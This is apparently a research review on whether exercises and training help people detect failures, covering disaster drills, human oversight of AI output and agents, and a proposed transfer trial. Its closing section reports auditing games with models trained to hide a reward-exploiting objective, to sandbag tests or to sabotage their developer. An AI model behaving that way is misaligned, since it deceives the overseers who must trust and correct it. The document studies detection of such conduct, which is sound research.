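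| Hospitals (Agboola and colleagues) | Performance in an exercise | Higher after three or more earlier exercises |
| Cybersecurity teams (Borchers and colleagues) | Performance in an exercise | Emails and computer logs helped predict which tasks a team completed |

The doctors' confidence doubled while their knowledge stayed the same, so relying on a feedback form can be misleading. Only 13 of them answered the second survey, so the study could have missed a modest gain in knowledge, but a large one is unlikely. The Iranian study is more encouraging, but the nurses who did the tabletop exercise also had two more hours of training, which may have helped as much as the discussion did.

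Agboola and colleagues have some of the better evidence that repeated exercises have an effect. Hospital size, teaching status, staff's years of experience and the number of recent training courses did not explain the scores. But hospitals that choose to hold many exercises may already be better organised. The test was also another tabletop exercise, so hospitals with more practice may have known better what to say in one. Even if they did respond better, it was to an emergency that the organisers had announced.

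The cybersecurity study is closer to an overseer's work because its teams had tasks such as investigating connections from suspicious addresses, though someone had already flagged the addresses. Borchers and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from a team's emails and activity logs whether it would complete each task. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, the model ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Teams also did better when their emails showed the kind of thinking the task required. For each step of mismatch, such as following a known procedure when the task required analysis, the odds of success fell by about a third.

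An instructor could use this to see which teams need help. It doesn't show whether the students learned anything they could use outside the exercise, and Borchers and colleagues leave testing that to future work.

Such tests are rare. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers on tabletop exercises and reviewed 14 in detail. Only three dealt with assessing participants, and only one of those proposed a structured method. Disaster research is similar. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) began with 6,883 titles and ended with 22 studies, none of them a randomised trial and only two about tabletop exercises. The studies reported greater familiarity and confidence, mostly based on participants' own accounts.

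Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies, most of them about tabletop exercises. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The review describes research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* adds that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing exercises are effective. The evidence is too thin to show that exercises don't work, and they may have benefits that nobody has measured, including for detection.

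Still, talking through an action may teach people less than doing it. Ledbury and colleagues note that someone who only pretends to fetch the key to a cupboard may find out in a real emergency that they don't know where the key is. Similarly, an AI overseer who tells the group "I would check the agent's log" may not discover during the exercise that the log is incomplete, or that reading it takes special training. Participants seem to sense this limitation. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, they gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps.

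### A bombing two months after the exercises

Occasionally, a real disaster follows an exercise so closely that researchers can ask what difference the exercise made. On 22 March 2017, 108 health staff in Manchester, mostly commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop about an incident with around 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff practised in real time how to distribute and treat the victims of a simulated bombing and shooting at the airport. Both exercises used a new plan for sending casualties to different hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed medical treatment.

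Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks, nearly all in Manchester. Those who had recently taken part in an exercise felt better trained than those who had not (average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06). But the two groups rated their own performance about the same (4.06 and 3.94) and were equally clear about their roles.

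Of the 28 survey participants who had attended Socrates, the hands-on exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the discussion. The comparison is rough because the groups are small, some people attended both exercises, and the two exercises suited different jobs.

In interviews, staff gave specific examples of what had helped. One had learned to keep operating theatres free for patients with head injuries. Others had fixed problems with the blood supply. The health service adopted the new casualty plan that night partly because it had worked in Socrates. Improvements like these also help staff who never attended an exercise, and several of those staff followed the lead of colleagues who had. This could explain why the two groups rated their performance so similarly, and the survey may therefore understate how much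 the exercises helped the hospitals as a whole.

Skryabina and colleagues relied on what people said about themselves months later, so they go too far in calling their findings strong objective evidence that the response improved. Ledbury and colleagues, who discuss the same study, conclude that any difference in performance between the two groups "remains elusive". Still, the examples are detailed enough to make a real benefit likely.

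The exercise helped people respond to an event much like the one they had practised, with a bomb and large numbers of badly injured people. *Hurricane Irene here gone and back again* describes another favourable case, in which a hospital's realistic hurricane exercise in 2009 closely matched the hurricane it faced in 2011. Neither case involved detection by the people who had practised. Hospital staff don't have to work out that a bomb has gone off when the ambulance service is already distributing the victims.

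### What the scenario took for granted

Official inquiries into two larger disasters reached less favorable conclusions. In July 2004, emergency officials in Louisiana spent five days planning for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that sent water over the levees protecting New Orleans, drove out more than a million people, and destroyed at least half a million buildings. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. In 2006, a US House committee concluded that the exercise showed that every level of government recognized the danger, but that officials had not finished putting its lessons into practice.

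The exercise had presented the flood as a fact. During Katrina, officials first had to find out whether there was a flood and what kind it was, because several levees and floodwalls broke rather than just overflowing. According to the US Senate's inquiry, reports of breaches reached the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre during the day. At six that evening, the centre still reported that, according to preliminary information, the levees had not been breached. Pam's scenario closely matched the disaster, but a scenario that begins with a flooded city cannot give anyone practice at weighing conflicting reports about whether the city is flooding.

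Britain's pandemic exercises also skipped the detection stage. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which was larger and more realistic than a tabletop. It opened in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic, so participants did not have to judge whether an outbreak abroad was dangerous or whether early action might contain it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Britain's plans assumed influenza and focused on coping with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing its spread.

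The government had learned of other weaknesses and was slow to correct them. Cygnus found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, but by June 2020 officials had completed only 8 of its 22 recommendations. Earlier in 2016, a smaller tabletop called Exercise Alice had raised quarantine and contact tracing in a scenario about MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus and is much more like COVID-19 than influenza is. The failure therefore lay partly in how the government followed up on relevant ideas that the exercises had already produced.

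In an inquiry, hindsight makes every omission look obvious. No exercise can include every sort of flood or virus, and a scenario with the wrong details can still prepare people better than no scenario. But participants may come to treat its assumptions as a forecast. The RAND exercises had a sensible safeguard against this. After officials had worked out how to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, the facilitators introduced a competing open-weight model with the same abilities and few safety restrictions. Anyone could download it and run it themselves, so pressure on a developer no longer solved the problem. Such a change makes people revise a plan, but the facilitators still tell them that the situation has changed.

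### Getting a warning acted on

The best defence of tabletop exercises is that noticing a failure achieves little unless the warning reaches someone who can act. The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing reported in 2021 that people at the arena had been suspicious of the bomber before the attack. A member of the public spoke to a steward about him, and a security guard who felt uneasy tried to radio but did not get through. During Katrina, too, some people knew about the levee breaches long before the operations centre accepted that they had happened.

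Exercises are well suited to this problem because participants can settle who receives a warning, how much evidence that person needs and who may stop the system. Brennen recommends that a response policy name the people who make decisions during an incident and explain how to triage, reproduce and verify incidents. A group can work out much of this in an exercise. Participants also meet the people they would have to call. A developer who has spent a morning with the security chief may be more willing to report that an agent proposed a strange upload, even if it might turn out to be harmless.

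Practice can speed up the response to a crisis. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each simulated two disasters at least four months apart. The time they needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5, and the share of expected actions they completed rose from 69% to 84%. After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved the one it had. These plans may explain much of the gain, and a tabletop exercise could lead to the same plans at lower cost. The study had no control group, and staff knew the format the second time, so the improvement in a real disaster could be smaller.

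If exercises help warnings get through, an organisation could catch more failures without any individual becoming better at detecting them. This would also help with new kinds of failure, because a developer can report a leak and a deleted database to the same person. However, someone must first suspect a problem, and a developer who approves an upload without thinking about it won't report it.

Exercises could prepare people for uncertain warnings much better than they usually do. The story about the leaked report could begin earlier, with a developer mentioning in passing that an agent was trying to publish something and that it was probably fine. The group would have to decide whether to look into it, what to check and how long to keep the agent running while they did. Some of these warnings should turn out to be harmless. In the worked example at the beginning, only about one alarm in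 eleven was real before training, and an organisation that has rehearsed only real emergencies may be badly prepared for false alarms.

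## What has been measured in people who check the work of AI systems?

Several recent experiments have measured how well people catch AI errors without red teaming or tabletop exercises. In most of them, people let a large share of the errors through.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers out of five, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI system had.

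When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI system than if they thought it came from a colleague. Their own grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 points with the colleague label, a difference of 14%. Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 22%, which they estimated with a regression. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

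The teachers behaved this way even though they rated the AI system less favourably than the human colleague, so a questionnaire about trust would have made them look wary. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* adds that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The researchers are now developing a course in AI oversight for teachers.

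The list of right answers made the error easy to find, so the experiment is better evidence about correcting errors than about detecting them. Every grade was also wrong, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. *EduPanel* (2026) did measure one. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of the system's output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1. They did well above guessing but still missed more than half of the errors. Noticing an error often didn't lead the experts to change their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right.

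People can do far worse when they have just come to trust the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped considerably, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

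### Checking an agent instead of an answer

People overseeing an agent have more to check, because it takes many steps before it produces a result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 people (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In the first, employees of a large technology firm used the agent for three everyday tasks at once, such as working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 had a wrong result. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

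Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In the third study, people using the display found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, a moderate gain in accuracy could easily go undetected, so the display may help more than these results suggest, but the added confidence is worrying. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A trainer who explains how an agent normally works may give people the same unwarranted confidence.

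Other superficial signs of quality, such as citations, can mislead people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with the help of a language model. When the model gave a wrong answer to a question that a physician had got right alone, the physician resisted it 92% of the time if no cited source seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time if one did. Supporting citations also raised the physicians' acceptance of correct answers from 34% to 77%. It was reasonable to give citations some weight, but the physicians still needed to check the answers.

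Some people trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. An exercise that only made these radiologists more suspicious of AI would probably worsen their performance.

### Warnings and courses

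The simplest form of training is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. The Berlin experiments could not show whether this helps, because they had no unwarned group. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) included an unwarned group. Participants classified images of fictional tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours was more common, a task people can do well by themselves. An AI system gave advice that was systematically wrong in one direction.

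Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed less of its bad advice. Telling others the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time, helped less. People tended to keep making the AI's mistake after it was gone, but those who knew about its errors did so less. A general warning about errors and bias helped in a similar way in a second experiment. In the third, people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it, so the warning protected them only partly.

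*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

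Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This average includes the three patients for whom the advice was sound, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. The 20 hours of training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the course may still have helped, because untrained doctors' scores might have fallen further. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some doctors to go without it.

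Employers could also keep testing people after a course. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals for periodic tests of employees and for "reliance drills" that monitor whether they rely on AI too much. These would work rather like the planted threats at airports.

### Teaching people where a model fails

General advice to be critical does not tell an overseer where to look. Passi and Singh include knowledge of an AI system's failure modes among the conditions for effective oversight, together with being able to observe the system, control it and intervene in time. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried to provide such knowledge systematically:

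1. They took a large set of questions with known answers and separated those the model got right from those it got wrong.
2. Software looked for patterns among the questions and described them in words.
3. People learned guidelines based on these patterns and practised applying them. A guideline might be "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable."
4. The researchers tested whether people and the model together gave more correct answers than before.

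The method worked for a model that recognises objects in images, but not for a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answering multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason and found a problem with the software's descriptions. When they tried the software on questions whose failure patterns they already knew, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched those patterns. People may therefore have studied vague or misleading lessons.

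They also questioned the final test. Someone may learn that a model is bad at statistics and still be unable to answer the statistics question without it, so a successful lesson may not raise the number of correct answers. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people whether they would use the model for a given question, and checked whether they had predicted its failures correctly. This measures whether people recognise a risk separately from whether they can deal with it.

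Twenty people took the new test before and after studying the original, imperfect lessons. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). Accuracy rose in ten categories of question, fell in four and stayed the same in one. In one of the ten, the questions matched none of the lessons. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions.

| Category of question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
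|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons specifically mentioned nearly all of the subjects in which people improved. In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied lessons that did not really fit. So the teaching mostly helped with the failures it named, and it could mislead people badly when they applied it to other questions, an effect called negative transfer.

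The overall gain is also less certain than its size suggests. Everyone answered the same questions twice, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from having thought about the questions before. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because a pilot with paid online workers had produced mostly unusable answers. They also judged the questions without seeing the model's replies, so they practised knowing when to be careful but not finding the mistake, which an overseer must also do.

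### Lessons that expire

Even a good lesson about a model's failures holds only for as long as the model keeps failing in that way. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a pattern is worth teaching. Let W be the questions a model gets wrong, C the questions it gets right, and G the questions that fit a certain pattern. Then

coverage = (number of questions in both G and W) ÷ (number in W)

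error ratio = (number of questions in both G and W) ÷ (number in both G and C)

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, among questions that fit the pattern. Stringham and colleagues used 0.5 as their threshold for teaching a pattern, which means the model gets at least one in three of those questions wrong.

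A lesson needs both. Suppose an invented model answers 1,000 mathematics problems and gets 100 wrong, and a later version gets only 40 wrong.

| Model and pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, fractions | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Old model, word problems | 80 | 420 | 80% | 0.19 |
| New model, fractions | 5 | 55 | 12.5% | 0.09 |

"Be careful with fractions" is a good lesson for the old model. "Be careful with word problems" covers most of that model's errors but is too broad, because anyone who follows it will reject more than five right answers for every wrong one. With the new model, the lesson about fractions is also a bad one, because a person who still follows it as the course taught rejects 11 right answers for every wrong one.

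Real models have changed in this way. Stringham and colleagues examined answers to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted into 49 skills. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills passed the threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one did, and it accounted for 11.2%. These counts exclude one skill on which a model got every problem wrong. Someone who had learned all five lessons for the older model would find at most one still worth following with the newer one.

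OpenAI released those models in 2023 and 2024, so the exact counts don't apply to today's models, which may fail in quite different places. Trainers still face the same problem, though. Better models tend to make fewer errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to sum up in a few rules. Someone who had perfectly memorised the lesson about GPT-4o would have had no warning of nearly 89% of its mistakes on those problems. Lessons about how to check an answer should stay useful longer than lessons about which answers to doubt, because they don't depend on a particular model's weaknesses.

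### What people do after seeing errors

People also learn about a model's failures by watching it fail, without anyone describing a pattern to them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* measured how this changes their reliance on the model. The 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They could then bid to use the tool on more diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

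The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids therefore fell as the tool failed more often, but by much less than its success rate did. Caution about losing money, or doubts about their ability to write instructions for the tool, could explain part of this.

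Failures on simple diagrams also lowered the bids by about as much as failures on complex ones. This looks more like a general loss of confidence in the tool than knowledge of where it fails, though the bids did not measure whether someone would recognise a faulty diagram.

In another experiment from 2026, 303 people worked with AI agents that attackers had turned against their users, in nine scenarios from everyday and professional life. Only 8.6% of them, about 26 people, noticed. In some scenarios, experts in the subject were more easily deceived than other participants. Over 90% of those who perceived a risk said afterwards that the experience had made them more cautious. This is weak evidence of training because it is self-reported, especially since these people had already been unusually alert. The same researchers found that people who were aware of a risk often did nothing to protect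 themselves.

### Programmers who learned what they had missed

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants received feedback as they judged whether an AI system's answers were right, using the system's stated confidence as a guide. Over the course of the experiment, they recognised more of the right answers and accepted fewer of the wrong ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They improved by learning how one system's confidence related to its accuracy, which may be of little use with a system where that relationship is different.

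Feedback can also leave people with only a memory of the right answer. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged whether videos were deepfakes, received corrections and then judged the same videos again. They corrected more errors than they introduced, but about a fifth of their judgements were wrong both times. Judging a video correctly after being told the answer is the least demanding degree of transfer.

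*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what an exercise is supposed to achieve. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions. The second round used new tasks and new defects.

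In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect.

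| Step reached | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

People checked just as often in both rounds, so the improvement did not come simply from more effort. They seem to have chosen their checks better, and they were clearly better at recognising what the checks revealed. The instructions had said from the start that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, so people apparently learned more from a failure than from a warning about it, as with the Berlin students.

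This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to train AI overseers, but it has several weaknesses. There was no control group, so people may have improved only because they had become used to the tasks and the software. The agent's three kinds of output came in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have worked out when to be careful. One participant said they checked more thoroughly after failing a task they thought they had done well, because the failure made them suspect a trap in the questions. Real jobs do not have a deliberate trap in one of every three tasks. The figures also count defects fixed, so they do not show whether people became more likely to find fault with correct programs.

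The improvement was shown only for new instances of a kind of failure that people had practised. In both rounds, the silent defect was a requirement or an unusual case that the agent had handled wrongly and the tests had not covered. Neither round tested whether people would notice a different kind of failure, such as an agent publishing a private file.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect and gave a rating. Their average confidence hardly changed after they saw their first results. Programming skill predicted how well they did better than confidence did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less, which suggests that using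 an agent often doesn't teach people how to check it.

The study also suggests that the alertness people gain from seeing a failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a program that visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the effect is real, a developer who leaves a workshop and approves a few harmless commands may already have lost some of the benefit.

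### Learning by checking

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) separates how reliable people think an AI assistant is from what they learn by checking it. This distinction may explain why one correct result undoes the effect of a failure, even though people can remember a useful rule for a year. The theory is about people who judge whether evidence supports a claim with an assistant's help, then read a correct explanation from another source.

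The first part of the theory describes how people form an opinion of the assistant:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + right verdicts seen) ÷ (k + all verdicts seen)

Here k is the weight a person gives the initial statement, counted in verdicts. Suppose someone reads that the assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this statement the weight of ten verdicts. After 30 right verdicts in a row, the perceived reliability is (8 + 30) ÷ 40, or 95%. The person now expects errors 5% of the time instead of the stated 20%, and checks less. A single correct verdict would change little under this formula, so the formula explains a gradual decline better than the sudden one among the programmers.

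The second part is the claim that people learn a rule mainly by trying to apply it themselves before they see the explanation, even if they fail. Reading an explanation without having checked anything teaches them much less. If so, an assistant that seems to make mistakes can teach people better than one that seems perfect, because they have more reason to check it. This advantage should disappear if the task itself forces people to check.

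Trattner gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial tested trained athletes. If the assistant says the evidence is insufficient, people can copy that answer without thinking. But to say which change to the trial would make the evidence sufficient, they have to notice that it tested the wrong people. A trainer could ask the same kind of question about the agent that proposed to publish an internal report. People can guess whether to approve the upload, but explaining which change would make it safe requires them to consider who could see the file.

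So far, Trattner has tested the theory only in computer simulations, which show what follows from its assumptions but not whether people behave that way. The theory builds on some promising research. Trattner cites studies in which rules for judging claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or by a podcast, still helped people a year later. A less encouraging study, which had no comparison group, found that people judged claims better during conversations with an AI system, but their accuracy on new claims without it fell over four weeks.

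Another limit of the theory is that it predicts how well people retain a rule but does not explain how they recognise that an unfamiliar case calls for it. Most readers of the general's story failed at this step, which matters most for noticing new failures. Experiments on people who check AI have not filled this gap. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published randomised study that trained people on some kinds of AI failure and then tested whether they could detect kinds left out of the training.

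## How could an AI exercise be tested for transfer?

A large company could run the missing experiment on transfer with methods that airports and crime laboratories already use. The experiment should take place during people's real work, because most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

Suppose several hundred of the company's developers approve the actions of coding agents. The trial would use two kinds of failure, destructive commands and leaks, and could go like this:

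1. A computer assigns each developer at random to one of four activities lasting half a day: red teaming an agent, a tabletop exercise, studying reports of past incidents, or reviewing ordinary agent output.
2. In each of the three training groups, half the people practise only on destructive commands and the other half only on leaks. Whichever kind a person did not practise is that person's held-out failure.
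3. About six weeks later, software begins to insert planted failures into everyone's normal queue. Each person gets one destructive command and one leak, in random order and at least a week apart. They also get two harmless look-alikes, such as the upload of a document that the company has already cleared for publication.
4. The software records which planted failures the developer stops, how long that takes, how many harmless actions the developer stops, and whether the developer reports the problem to anyone.
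5. At the end, the researchers tell everyone what they planted and show each person what they missed.

Half the people practise on destructive commands and the other half on leaks. If everyone practised on destructive commands, a poor result on leaks could mean either that the training did not transfer or that leaks are harder to spot. The order is random because catching one planted failure may make people more careful for a while.

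*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, uses a similar method to count false alarms. The AI reviewers get a clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors. The researchers spread each paper's twelve errors over three copies because a real paper would rarely contain so many.

Logs of which files a developer opened would help explain the misses. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' gaze, but few employees would accept that at work.

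### What each comparison shows

The most important comparison is between the training groups and the ordinary-review group on held-out failures. If people who did red teaming catch more of these failures than the ordinary-review group, without stopping more harmless actions, the exercise has helped them notice a kind of failure they did not practise. The same comparison on practised failures shows whether the exercise helped them notice the kinds it covered.

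Without the ordinary-review group, the researchers could only compare people with their own earlier performance. People might improve over those weeks because they got used to the agent, because its maker released a better version, or because a leak at another company was in the news. Stringham and colleagues had this problem in their study of 20 people. The ordinary-review group also gets an extra half day of practice with normal output, the kind of practice that helped the novice baggage screeners. If the exercise doesn't improve detection more than this practice does, there is little reason to use it as detection training.

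False alarms could change the conclusion. If the ordinary-review group catches 20% of the held-out failures and stops 3% of harmless actions, while the red-teaming group catches 40% and stops about 10%, both have a d' of about 1.0. The red teamers are then more suspicious but no better at telling failures from harmless actions. Each developer handles hundreds of harmless actions, so the software can measure the false-alarm rate precisely. The look-alikes are a harder test, because someone may approve routine commands as readily as before but now reject every upload.

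Comparing red teaming with studying past incidents shows whether attacking a system trains people better than reading about failures, which costs much less to organise.

The tabletop exercise might mainly improve what people do after they notice something. To test this, the researchers could end the trial by giving everyone a failure too obvious to miss and recording who reports it, to whom and how fast. Comparing reporting rates only among developers who caught a failure would be misleading, because the people who catch failures may differ from one group to another. To compare detection speed, it is better to use the share of each whole group that caught a failure within, say, ten minutes. An average time that leaves out people who never noticed the failure can make a group look quick even when most of its members missed it.

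### How many people it would take

Each person gives one answer about held-out failures, caught or missed. Let p₁ be the share that the ordinary-review group catches, p₂ the share that a training group catches, and p̄ the average of the two. The number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% level, which means that if training makes no difference, the trial will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.842 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists. For a rise from 20% to 40%, p̄ is 0.3, and the formula gives

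n = [1.96 × √0.42 + 0.842 × √0.40]² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 3.25 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 81.2

which rounds up to 82 people.

| Caught after ordinary review | Caught after training | People per group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 328 |
| 20% | 30% | 294 | 1,176 |

Halving the improvement makes the trial more than three times as large, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Testing three kinds of training against ordinary review would take more people than these numbers suggest, because each added comparison raises the risk of a false success by chance. A standard correction raises the group sizes to 109 and 392. Telling red teaming from incident study could take still more people, since two useful kinds of training probably differ less from each other than from no training. If the catch rate were 30% after one and 40% after the other, the trial would need 356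 people in each group, before any correction.

Because failures are rare, testing for transfer costs more. If the researchers plant one held-out failure per thousand actions, the smaller trial has to follow 328 people through about 328,000 actions in total to get one answer from each person. By comparison, Stringham and colleagues' whole study cost $390.

Planting more failures would give more results per person. With four held-out failures per person, and a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, each group would need about 118 people instead of 294. But planting more failures would also make them less rare, and their rarity is what makes the job hard.

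Most organisations have too few overseers for such a trial, so several would have to pool their staff. They would also need a pilot study to get the difficulty right. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found them far too easy for AI reviewers. Deleting necessary information as well as inserting mistakes produced better errors. A comparable omission for a developer to catch would be an agent silently skipping a backup before changing a database.

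### Games with a hidden fault

Researchers already have some material from auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in an AI model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a language model that had a hidden objective.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring answers. The makers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several of them found the objective, mostly by using samples of the training data, and the team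 without access to that data failed.

This result helps in deciding what access auditors need, but the game measured whether teams succeeded, not whether practice improved them. It had no untrained comparison group and no later test on a different objective. It also had no harmless models, as Taylor and Bloom note in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, so it could not measure false alarms.

The researchers tested the model itself for transfer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it for public use. Like the original makers, they left five biases out of the later training, and their model exploited those five as well. Researchers could test auditors in an equivalent way, by having them practice on some hidden objectives and then play a final game with a different one.

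A game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, came closer to this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models to classify in a practice game and told them the results. The team mostly succeeded but missed one sandbagging model. In the final game, with five new models, it classified only one correctly. It judged all three harmless models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed" was one that was in fact a sandbagging model. After it got permission to train the models as part of its tests, it classified two of the five correctly.

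The drop does not prove that practice was useless, because the makers had barely tried to hide the faults in the practice game. With one team and ten models in all, Taylor and colleagues do not estimate detection rates. A fair test of practice would need many teams, randomly assigned to play the practice game or skip it.

How hard the models are to catch can affect the results of an exercise more than anything else. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher worked with an AI auditing agent to examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they did.

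Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why larger human studies are scarce. People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, auditors vary in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is "near-impossible". Anthropic therefore built AI auditors, which solved the 2025 game 13% of the time, or 42% when many worked in parallel and combined their findings. AI auditors are ideal for comparing tools because they can play repeatedly, but their results don't show whether people learn from practice.

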